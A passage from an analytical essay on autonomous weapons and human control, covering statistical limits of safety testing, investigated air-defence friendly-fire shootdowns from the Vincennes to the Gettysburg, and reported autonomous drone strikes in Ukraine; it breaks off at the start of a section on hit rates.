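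Automation and human control can also interfere with each other. A U.S. Air Force accident report describes a Reaper that a pilot had just landed by hand, with the throttle lever at idle. Three seconds after touchdown, the drone lost its link to the control station. As programmed for a lost link, its software applied full power and took off again. Six seconds later the link came back, and control automatically returned to the pilot, whose throttle lever was still at idle. The pilot's action and the software's response each made sense separately. This is a small example of the interactions that normal accident theory describes, and neither "human error" nor "machine error" quite fits it.

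### Pulling up before the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. They may have blacked out during a hard turn, lost track of which way is up or concentrated too long on a target. The automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain map to work out where the aircraft is heading. If the aircraft is about to crash, the system takes control at the last instant and pulls up, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*.

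The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives totals of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory also attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to the type of crash the system is designed to prevent, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of these deaths. If both figures are right, Auto GCAS could prevent almost three-quarters (73.5%) of all F-16 deaths, though this is a developer's estimate and not a measured fall in deaths. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in spring 2026, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

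The individual saves are more convincing than most of the rates in this section, because we can tell what would have happened to an unconscious pilot in a dive without comparing thousands of flights. These saves are strong evidence that a machine can sometimes do better than a highly trained person whose own life is at stake.

But Auto GCAS overrides the pilot only to prevent a crash into the ground, which almost nobody wants. The closest equivalent in a weapon would be a device that blocks it from firing at a friendly aircraft or a hospital. An army could fit such a device to a human-operated weapon and get the benefit without letting a machine start attacks.

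### Flying safely and choosing the right target

The Air Force's mishap rate is the number of mishaps divided by the hours flown. A Reaper that flies for 20 hours, destroys the wrong house and lands safely will normally lower that rate, because the flight adds 20 hours and the strike isn't counted as a mishap.

Flying and targeting are also different problems. The Shadow's automatic landing system guides it to a fixed runway, using a radar beside the runway that tracks the aircraft and equipment on board that replies to the radar. If a gust pushes the Shadow too far off its path, the system breaks off the landing and tries again. An enemy may also try to deceive a targeting system, whereas no one disguises the mountains that Auto GCAS has to avoid.

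A weapon that looks for fighters among civilians has none of these advantages. Its targets hide, and it can't undo a shot and try again.

Feedback is also much worse for targeting systems than for landing systems. Observers know within seconds whether a landing has worked, so engineers can find out what went wrong and fix it. After an attack on a building, it may take months to establish who was inside, and sometimes nobody ever does. A landing system might therefore improve quickly with use while a targeting system keeps making the same mistake.

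The flying record still deserves some weight, because tiredness, overload and fixation affect people who choose targets as well as people who fly. Some targeting is also more like landing a plane than searching for fighters in a town. Phalanx looks for small, fast objects heading for the ship, usually over open water, and few civilian objects fit that description. Success with automated flying is therefore a better reason for optimism about weapons like Phalanx than about weapons that hunt people.

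### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose an army tests a new autonomous weapon 100 times and it never attacks the wrong target. A weapon that averages one such mistake in every 50 attacks would still pass the same test about 13% of the time.

In general, if a weapon has a probability *p* of making a mistake in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* trials without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

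(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The 100 clean trials above give a bound of 3%. The army needs about 3,000 clean trials to lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to lower it to 1 in 10,000. If the Gray Eagle's automatic system had completed its 20,000 launches and recoveries without a failure, the bound would be about 1 in 6,700.

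The bound is the highest rate consistent with the evidence, so the true rate could be much lower. A single failure in *n* trials raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the army would then need about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Even a very low upper bound on the accident rate can allow many accidents. An army could run 30,000 trials without an accident and still be unable to rule out about 200 attacks on its own side in a campaign with two million encounters with friendly aircraft, as in the previous section's example.

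The trials also have to resemble the conditions of war. A hundred attacks on the same target in the same weather are closer to one trial than to a hundred. Three thousand accident-free trials on a test range in Nevada give an upper bound on the accident rate for attacks on that range, but the bound may be far too low for a city where an enemy is trying to fool the sensors. If engineers change the software, they need a reason to think the old trials still apply. They can easily run millions of trials in simulation, but the resulting bound applies only to simulated attacks.

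### Comparing two weapons

Showing that one weapon is safer than another usually takes more data than showing that it is fairly safe. Suppose people using a human-operated weapon attack the wrong target in 1 of every 1,000 attacks, and an autonomous weapon does so in 1 of every 2,000, making it twice as safe by this measure. How many attacks would have to be recorded to show the difference?

By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists (the power). These choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve. The number of attacks needed with each weapon is approximately

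*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. Here,

*n* ≈ 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.00049975) / 0.0005² ≈ 47,000.

So it would take about 47,000 attacks with each weapon, or 94,000 in total. The formula gives very different answers for other error rates, even when one weapon is still twice as safe as the other.

| Error rates compared | Attacks needed with each weapon | Mistakes expected |
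|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 43 and 22 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 46 and 23 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 | 47 and 24 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 470,000 | 47 and 24 |

In every row, it takes about 70 mistakes to tell which weapon is better. The safer both weapons are, the more attacks it takes to produce that many mistakes. Smaller differences are also much harder to detect. If the autonomous weapon's error rate were 0.09% instead of 0.05%, each weapon would have to make about 1.5 million attacks.

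A large war can involve tens of thousands of attacks, but investigators would have to find out what each one hit. If they discovered only half of the mistakes made with each weapon, the number of attacks needed would double to about 94,000 for each weapon. Finding a larger share of one weapon's mistakes than the other's would be worse, because more data wouldn't fix it. An autonomous weapon that records video of every attack could look more dangerous than a rifle only because it leaves better evidence.

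Commanders would also have to use both kinds of weapon in similar circumstances, and they have good reasons not to. They might keep autonomous weapons for empty desert and use human-operated ones in towns, or send autonomous weapons to places too dangerous for people. Either choice could produce a large difference in error rates between two equally accurate weapons. In a trial, researchers can avoid this by assigning weapons to targets at random, but few commanders would allow that in battle.

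Testers can save time by making the trials harder. If decoys and bad weather raise the error rates to 10% for one weapon and 5% for the other, they need only 430 attacks with each. But the weapon that copes better with decoys may not make fewer mistakes in ordinary conditions.

Small trials can still expose a bad weapon quickly. A weapon that attacks the wrong target one time in ten has only about a 4% chance of getting through 30 trials without a mistake.

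## Investigated accidents with automated air defences

A thorough accident investigation can establish what the machine reported, what the crew did and how long they had to act, although one accident can't give us an accident rate. Air defences are the best weapons to study this way because they have selected targets automatically for decades, at least 89 armed forces use them, and the government responsible usually has to explain why one destroyed the wrong aircraft.

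### How an air defence decides to fire

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, examined 28 air-defence systems. A typical system has radars, a command module that processes their data, and launchers that fire missiles or shells. When a radar detects an object, the system calculates the object's speed and direction and keeps a running record of it, called a track. It compares the track with the expected flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft. Some systems also send a radio query that friendly military aircraft answer automatically, using identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. An aircraft that doesn't reply isn't necessarily hostile, because it may be civilian or the equipment at either end may be broken. If there are several threats, the command module ranks them by preset rules.

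Before launch, a person can correct a track's label or add information that the radar can't provide, such as an airline's timetable. Whether the system then needs an operator's approval to fire depends on its mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the two modes of the Patriot, an American system that attacks both aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the attack. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The same launcher is therefore a semi-autonomous weapon in the first mode and a supervised autonomous weapon in the second. In either mode, the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

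Hawley calls these arrangements "in-the-loop" and "on-the-loop" control. They are very different on paper but may differ little in practice if the operator has no time to think. Many short-range air defences can fire about six seconds after detecting a target. Bode and Watts argue that, at such speeds, a requirement for human approval can become little more than a brief chance to say no.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

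John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s. The Patriot's engineers had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A high risk of mistakes might be acceptable in a nuclear war, but the Patriot operates in lower airspace, which is more crowded and where objects are easier to confuse. Early studies suggested that the automatic mode was too brittle to use against aircraft, and the Army initially told crews not to use it.

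In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to manage every step of an attack. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft but no shootdowns. In Hawley's view, this success made the Army complacent.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit's software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The rules allowed the unit to defend itself against such a missile, and it shot the Tornado down.

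Commanders then apparently wanted to double-check targets before any further attack. They left the system in automatic mode but told crews to put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire. Later, electromagnetic interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He only wanted to prepare for an attack, but the units under him were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor approached its supposed target, it switched on its seeker. There was no ballistic missile, but a US Navy F/A-18 was nearby, and the interceptor destroyed it.

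An Army board concluded that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight, because both crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

The second shootdown closely resembles the accidents described by Perrow's normal accident theory, which Hawley cites. Putting the launchers on standby was a sensible precaution. But combined with automatic mode, it meant that an order to prepare the launchers would also make them fire, and the officer who gave the order either didn't know this or forgot it.

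After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units fired no more missiles in that phase of the war. Such tight central control is effective at preventing fratricide, but it could have left troops undefended, because a ballistic missile will often hit before a unit can get permission to fire. Hawley says it was lucky that there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at.

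He counts two fratricides among 11 ballistic-missile engagements, although the software had mistaken the Tornado for a different type of missile. That is a rate of 18%, but with so few engagements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. The rate is a share of engagements, not the chance that a Patriot will attack a friendly aircraft it detects. To calculate that chance, we would also need to know how many friendly aircraft the Patriots tracked but did not attack.

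### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft and ships and controls the weapons used against them. Some analysts think the crew trusted Aegis too little, the opposite of the Patriot crews' mistake.

Bode and Watts describe how an earlier attack had made American captains more willing to fire. In 1987, the crew of the *Stark* observed an Iraqi jet for an hour, but the captain decided not to fire, and the jet attacked the ship. Afterwards, new rules gave captains in the region much more freedom to use force.

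The airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used, while the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. It didn't answer their radio warnings, probably because its pilot wasn't listening to those channels. The crew decided to fire only four minutes after the airliner first appeared on radar.

During that time, the crew told the captain that the aircraft was descending, although Aegis correctly showed it climbing. A change of track number may have caused the confusion. Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474, then automatically changed its number to 4131 and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet that was landing on an aircraft carrier. The captain didn't know about the change. Anyone who looked up 4474 would probably have seen an aircraft descending. The officer responsible for air defence could have caught the mistake by checking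 the display, but didn't.

The Pentagon's investigators concluded that Aegis had performed as designed. It couldn't recognise types of aircraft, so people had to make that judgement. The investigators thought combat stress had probably contributed to the crew's errors.

A nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had the same radar data but no Aegis. Its captain held fire because he didn't think the aircraft was behaving like a combat jet. His specialists recognised the airliner's civilian transponder code at almost the moment the *Vincennes* fired.

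The disaster led to a seven-year research project and changes to the Aegis displays. Aegis had worked as its designers intended, but the Navy evidently thought that a better design could make such mistakes less likely.

### MH17 and PS752

On 17 July 2014, a missile from a Buk air defence system shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (MH17) over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. International investigators concluded that the system had come from Russia and had fired from territory that pro-Russian separatists controlled. Russia has denied any involvement.

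A Buk battery normally includes a vehicle with a large search radar and a separate command vehicle, but the launcher that shot down MH17 was apparently operating alone in a field. Its crew would have known the target's altitude but had no connection to civilian air traffic control. The Buk had IFF, but the operators had to judge whether an unidentified aircraft was civilian or military. Ukraine had lost more than ten military aircraft over the region in the previous four weeks, and some experts think the crew mistook the airliner for a military transport.

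On 8 January 2020, an Iranian Tor-M1 air defence unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 (PS752) over Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defences were on high alert. The head of Iran's aviation authority initially said a missile strike was "scientifically" impossible. Within days, Iranian officials admitted their forces had shot down the plane and blamed human error.

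In both cases, a person seems to have decided to fire, though Bode and Watts say it is still uncertain how much the Buk's crew left to the machine. More automation might not have saved either airliner. In automatic mode, the Tor targets every object its IFF doesn't recognise as friendly, and it can reportedly launch a missile eight seconds after identifying a target. The older types of Buk may also have been poor at recognising civilian aircraft, because their designers were preparing for a war against NATO.

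### The *Gettysburg* fires on its own side

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, launched drones and anti-ship missiles at the American aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts in the Red Sea. The cruiser *Gettysburg*, which was responsible for the group's air defence, then fired a missile at one of the *Truman*'s own F/A-18 fighters as it returned to land. Both crew members saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. About a minute later, the cruiser fired at another F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. The cruiser also targeted a third but didn't fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

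Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF had failed intermittently during the deployment, but the sailors on duty didn't know it wasn't working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. Observers on board thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. Two of the jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the one the ship hit had been mistaken for a Houthi anti-ship missile.

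After the first launch, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire.

The Navy's investigators faulted both people and equipment. They concluded that the captain was wrong to fire, given all the information available to him, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. They also found that the ship had been with the rest of the group for only seven of the previous 45 days. The faults in IFF weren't limited to the *Gettysburg*, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting problems with Aegis.

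Human approval, which Scharre likens to a circuit breaker, didn't stop the *Gettysburg* from firing at a second friendly jet, because the crew still held the belief that had led them to fire at the first. Human approval may have saved the third jet. Having a person approve every attack is most useful when something happens between attacks to change that person's mind, and a minute may be too short for that.

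### The Gulf in 2026

The American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026 soon produced more cases. On the night of 1–2 March, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in 'apparent friendly fire,' American military says* reported that US Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses". That phrase suggests a missile battery, so the case could easily be mistaken for an accident with an automated system.

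In May, however, the Congressional Research Service attributed all three losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, according to Military Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026). If that is right, a human pilot made the same mistake three times. The repeated mistakes that Scharre worries about with autonomous weapons can also happen with human-operated ones.

An explosion over a residential neighbourhood in Bahrain on 9 March injured 32 people, but it is uncertain whether it was an accident. Bahrain and the United States blamed an Iranian drone. Lewis, Duitsman and Lair examined video and photographs in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*. They have moderate-to-high confidence that an American-operated Patriot missile passed over the neighbourhood at the time, and they think its explosion caused most of the damage. They found no drone debris.

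Bahrain later acknowledged that a Patriot was involved but said it had intercepted a drone and saved lives, according to Military Times' *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* (2026). Neither government has provided evidence of a drone. If there was one, the Patriot may have hit the right target and still injured people below. If there wasn't, it may have attacked a false target, as in 2003, or malfunctioned in flight. We would also need to know which mode the Patriot was in to tell what this case implies about autonomy.

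### Would full autonomy have made a difference?

The table estimates what would have happened in each of the better-documented cases with the same sensors and information but nobody able to intervene. The last column involves some guesswork.

| Case | What failed | Could a person have stopped it? | Would a fully autonomous version have fired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The crew misread the altitude and misidentified the aircraft | Yes, the captain made the decision | Unclear, it depends on the rules for unidentified aircraft |
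| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | The software classified a jet as a missile | Yes, by questioning the classification or aborting the missile | Yes |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Interference created a false track, and an officer misunderstood the effect of his order | Yes, by leaving the launchers on standby or aborting the missile | Yes, and probably sooner |
| MH17, 2014 | The crew probably mistook an airliner for a military aircraft | Probably, before launch | Probably |
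| PS752, 2020 | The crew misidentified an airliner during an alert | Yes, but possibly within seconds | Probably |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | IFF and Link 16 were unreliable, and the crew had lost track of friendly aircraft | Yes, the captain made the decision | Possibly, if it relied on the same faulty data |

It is not clear that full autonomy would have prevented any of these six shootdowns. In four of them, a fully autonomous weapon would certainly or probably have fired too. But in every case, people probably had a chance to stop the attack and didn't take it, so having a person in charge was not much of a safeguard either.

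The comparison is a little unfair to autonomous systems, because it assumes old equipment. A modern system might recognise an airliner from its shape or its transponder signal. But designers could also give that information to a human crew, so the improvement wouldn't necessarily be a reason to remove the crew.

### Why crews don't intervene

General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate the Patriot shootdowns, described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very bad at such work. They struggle to stay alert through long uneventful periods, and when something does happen, they need time to understand it before they can make a sensible decision. Experiments on automation bias can test parts of this explanation.

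Hawley blames the Army more than the crews. After 1991, the Army reduced crews' experience and training, although automation had made their job harder in some ways. An operator who only intervenes when the machine is wrong needs to understand it well enough to recognise its errors. Instead, crews practised rote drills and learned to trust the system without question. Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully autonomous.

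Hawley had warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. He says a member of the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003, though this is his own account and deserves some caution. He also says researchers in his field are good at predicting what kinds of error people will make but very weak at predicting how many or when.

After 2003, the Army added more oversight of decisions to fire and used scenarios like the ones in Iraq to teach operators to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened their training, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

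Hawley's experience is also a warning about vague standards. For about 20 years, American air defences had operated under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. He found that the requirement had little effect on how the Army designed or used these systems. Officials could claim to meet it by putting someone at the control station, even if that person could not realistically intervene.

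Bode and Watts argue that in many air defences, each added piece of automation has moved operators further from active control towards passive supervision. Operators now have less to do but are supposed to catch the machine's mistakes in a few seconds, which requires them to understand both the machine and the situation outside. Bode and Watts think operators have meaningful control only if they have this understanding and can question the machine's choice of target. They conclude that human control has become meaningless in some attacks, and support a new treaty to protect it.

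They studied only the most prominent disasters in detail, so their evidence is better for showing that supervision can fail than for estimating how often it does. Hawley's conclusion is also more moderate, as he accepts that air defences should be highly automated when they face many ballistic missiles at once. Operators who insisted on checking every target could be overwhelmed, so trusting the machine too little could also get people killed.

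### Did people fail a system that worked?

Officials often blame the people involved. Iran attributed PS752 to human error, and the Army's board wanted to reprimand the tactical director. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the *Gettysburg* shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion and sailors who didn't speak up forcefully enough. This summary leaves out the faults in IFF and Link 16, which the investigators described at length.

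If operators failed a working system, removing them might be safer. This argument is most plausible for the *Vincennes*. Aegis had the correct altitude and the crew got it wrong, so a weapon using its own data wouldn't have registered the airliner as descending. But it still wouldn't have identified the aircraft as an airliner, so it would have needed a rule for unidentified aircraft that approach and don't answer warnings. Whether the 290 people on board survived would have depended on how cautious that rule was.

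A cautious rule can also lead to deaths. The captain of the *Stark* held fire and lost 37 sailors. A person or machine that fires more readily will miss fewer real attacks but hit more harmless aircraft, unless it also becomes better at telling them apart. With an autonomous weapon, someone has to make this trade-off in advance. They would have far longer than four minutes to think and wouldn't be under fire, but they wouldn't know about the particular aircraft. If every ship used the same rule, a bad choice would also affect all of them, whereas in 1988 two captains with the same radar data made different decisions and one of them was right.

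Human error alone doesn't explain the Patriot shootdowns. The software misclassified the Tornado and later reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Before the F/A-18 was hit, only the standby order kept the launchers from firing at the false track. People could have done more to catch the system's errors, but removing them would have removed that check altogether.

The *Gettysburg* accident involved both faulty equipment and a confused crew. The investigators thought the captain had enough information to avoid firing, so a better crew might have coped with the faults. Working equipment might also have prevented the mistake.

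### The accidents that nobody hears about

In all six cases in the table, every safeguard failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an air defence system targets friendly aircraft 100 times and its operators stop 95 of the attacks. The public hears about five shootdowns, and each time an operator was at the controls and failed to intervene. Someone who knew only about those five might conclude that operators are useless, even though they had prevented 95% of the mistaken attacks.

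Armed forces rarely publish reports of averted accidents like these. Hawley heard about the close calls of the 1991 Gulf War only through anecdotes. Armed forces also don't usually publish how often automatic attacks hit the right target, which makes the machines look worse than they are. Air Force Times reported that Houthi forces had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times by the time of the *Gettysburg* shootdown, but that figure doesn't show how many attacks the ships' defences stopped, or in which mode.

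Some accidents may also be missing from the record. Bahrain acknowledged the Patriot's involvement only after Reuters asked about it, 12 days after the explosion. Lewis and colleagues relied partly on a video filmed about a kilometre from the launch site. Without it, the official account of an Iranian drone attack might have gone unchallenged.

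## Drones that choose their own targets in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine use small attack drones that fly out to targets on the ground, often near civilians, whereas air defences attack objects that approach them, usually in the sky. A few of these drones now choose their own targets. Most of the evidence about them comes from Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, who have an interest in the weapons' reputation.

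### Guided drones and searching drones

In an ordinary attack, a pilot steers the drone by radio and watches through its camera. Both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many such drones fail before they reach a target, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Engineers on both sides responded with software that steers the drone for the last few seconds, even if jamming has cut the link, once the operator has found and designated a target. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. Such a drone is a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person has chosen what it will hit.

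Operators send other drones to an area without designating a target. The drone's software then looks for a type of object it has learned to recognise, such as a fuel tank. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), the Ukrainian drone expert Beskrestnov says an operator can tell such a drone to fly in a certain direction and look for the first warehouse. These drones are autonomous weapons, although they may have the same airframe, camera and computer as a guided drone.

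By late 2026, last-mile guidance was routine. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that Ukrainian units use more than 70 systems that rely on AI and computer vision to strike targets, and that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold during the year. But the ministry doesn't give the starting number. Such strikes could still be a small minority, since Ukraine can make more than 8 million piloted attack drones a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026).

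Drones that search for their own targets were much rarer. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found in March 2025 that Ukraine's systems typically didn't find, select and attack targets by themselves. Russia may have moved faster. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* says Ukrainian analysts took apart a Russian model, the V2U, and found none of the parts an operator would need to control it. It also says observers saw V2Us choose targets independently. Beskrestnov says Russian forces used V2Us against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. Ukraine has also been testing drones that search for their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. No public count of these flights seems to exist for either side.

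### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front line. One missed the station, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

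The New York Times published its investigation of the strike on 24 August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the findings in detail. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators told the newspaper that nobody was flying the drone. Its operators had programmed it to fly to the petrol station, where its software would pick the exact object to attack. The newspaper's sources think it was most likely heading for the propane tanks.

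Early official reports differed slightly. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026), quoting the regional administration, reported that a drone had hit the grounds of a petrol station, killing two people and wounding nine. Russian drones attacked several petrol stations in the city that day, so officials may have combined casualties from more than one strike.

The wreckage is good evidence that the drones flew without a pilot. They carried cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and none of the six was transmitting. But as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone with no antenna might be following a programmed route to fixed coordinates. An Nvidia minicomputer, a model that costs a few hundred dollars and is popular with students, is stronger evidence that the drones chose their own targets. The Russians hadn't encrypted it,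 so investigators could look at the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the code that specified which objects it should recognise and attack.

This evidence has two gaps. Reporters photographed the computers inside two drones that had failed to explode, but the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so readers have to take the Ukrainian investigators' word that it worked in the same way. The second gap is that code shows only what a drone could do. To know what this one selected in its last seconds, investigators would need a log or video, and the published accounts mention neither. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians, but according to Rzeczpospolita she said this depended on the findings being confirmed.

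The drone may also not have been an autonomous weapon. If its operators had selected this petrol station, the software only chose which part of it to hit, and the drone was semi-autonomous. If the drone would have attacked any propane tank it came across, including one behind somebody's house, it was choosing its own targets. Hindustan Times describes the drone as choosing its own targets, and Meduza's account is compatible with either possibility.

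### What went wrong, and for whom?

The accident looks like a flight error. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the drone failed to clear a building. If it was heading for the propane tanks, its software had selected the target the operators wanted but then flew the drone into a wall. The software could also have mistaken something else for a tank, but nothing published suggests that it did.

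A pilot might have steered round the building if the video was clear, but might have hit the same wall if it had just turned to static.

The choice of a petrol station was deliberate. According to Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви*, the regional governor said Russian forces had been attacking the city's petrol stations since the morning. УНН's *Армия рф атаковала АЗС в Запорожье* (2026) reported that they hit another on 9 July, killing one person. Ukrainian authorities opened a criminal case for murder and violations of the laws of war. An army may lawfully attack fuel that supplies its enemy's forces unless the expected harm to civilians is disproportionate. Blowing up propane tanks next to an apartment building would have endangered civilians even if the drone had flown perfectly.

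A tally of unintended engagements would probably include this strike, because the drone hit a building that nobody seems to have aimed at. It might not have included the strike if the drone had reached the tanks, as its operators intended, and killed ten people.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths, given that the operators chose a category of target and not a victim. It's a fair question about criminal law, but it also applies to human-operated weapons, since a gun crew that shells a petrol station doesn't choose its victims either.

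### The test near Bakhmut

Ukraine may have used drones that search for their own targets against people in 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, told New Scientist in 2026 that ten quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar without anyone selecting the targets. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* reports that the drones flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode" and searched an area for targets. They sent back no video. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that operators checked afterwards with piloted drones and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

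Kokhanovskyy is the only named source for this claim. He sells drones, so he has a reason to say they work, although he also says Ukrainian restrictions kept the project from going further. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, since Ukraine officially doesn't use weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats the deaths as established, but the evidence isn't strong enough to establish them.

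If the account is right, the main safeguard was where the drones were used. They started searching only after flying several kilometres, which should have taken them past Ukrainian troops, and they searched a heavily contested part of the front where civilians were presumably scarce. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead", and he made no claim that the software could tell people apart.

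Confining a weapon to one area protects people outside it, even if the software is crude. But this depends on the drone navigating correctly and on the commander being right about who is in the area. A farmer who had stayed behind, or a soldier trying to surrender, would have been in as much danger as any other soldier. The drones at Zaporizhzhia were also confined to one area, around a petrol station, but that gave civilians no protection because the area was full of them.

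The trials in Crimea are harder to judge. According to Digital Trends, Ukraine used autonomous systems there against fuel stores and military equipment, and Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, said they had killed no civilians. He was in a position to know, but he also had an interest in defending the programme. Even 30 attacks with no civilian deaths would be compatible, by the rule of three, with a deadly mistake in as many as one attack in ten.

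### Hit rates

The best-known figures on machine guidance come from a CSIS study of March 2025. It put the hit rate at about 10–20% for piloted drones and about 70–80% for drones with autonomous navigation, a 3.5- to 8-fold improvement. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells a guidance module, claims only a 2- to 5-fold improvement, according to Hindustan Times. It seems wise to treat the CSIS figures with caution, since even a company selling the technology claims less.

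A Ukrainian test in September 2026 gives them some support. Seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. The drone had to fly two kilometres and lock on from at least 500 metres away, after which the pilot let go of the controls. Six of the seven companies hit the vehicle at least twice and passed.

If a drone has a probability *p* of hitting on each attempt, the probability that it passes is

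*p*² × (3 − 2*p*).

A drone that hits 70% of the time would have a 78% chance of passing, and one that hits 80% of the time would have a 90% chance. At those rates, we would expect five or six of seven companies to pass, so the result fits CSIS's range. But it is weak evidence, because even a drone that hits only half the time would have a 50% chance of passing.

The ministry describes this as its first large-scale test of the technology with a single scenario and clear criteria. The test was a step towards a centralised standard in a country where more than 200 companies make drones with AI, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026). But the criterion was whether the drone hit the vehicle, and the ministry's description mentions no civilian cars for the drone to avoid, so a company could pass with software that would lock on to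 a school bus.

### Why a hit isn't always a good thing

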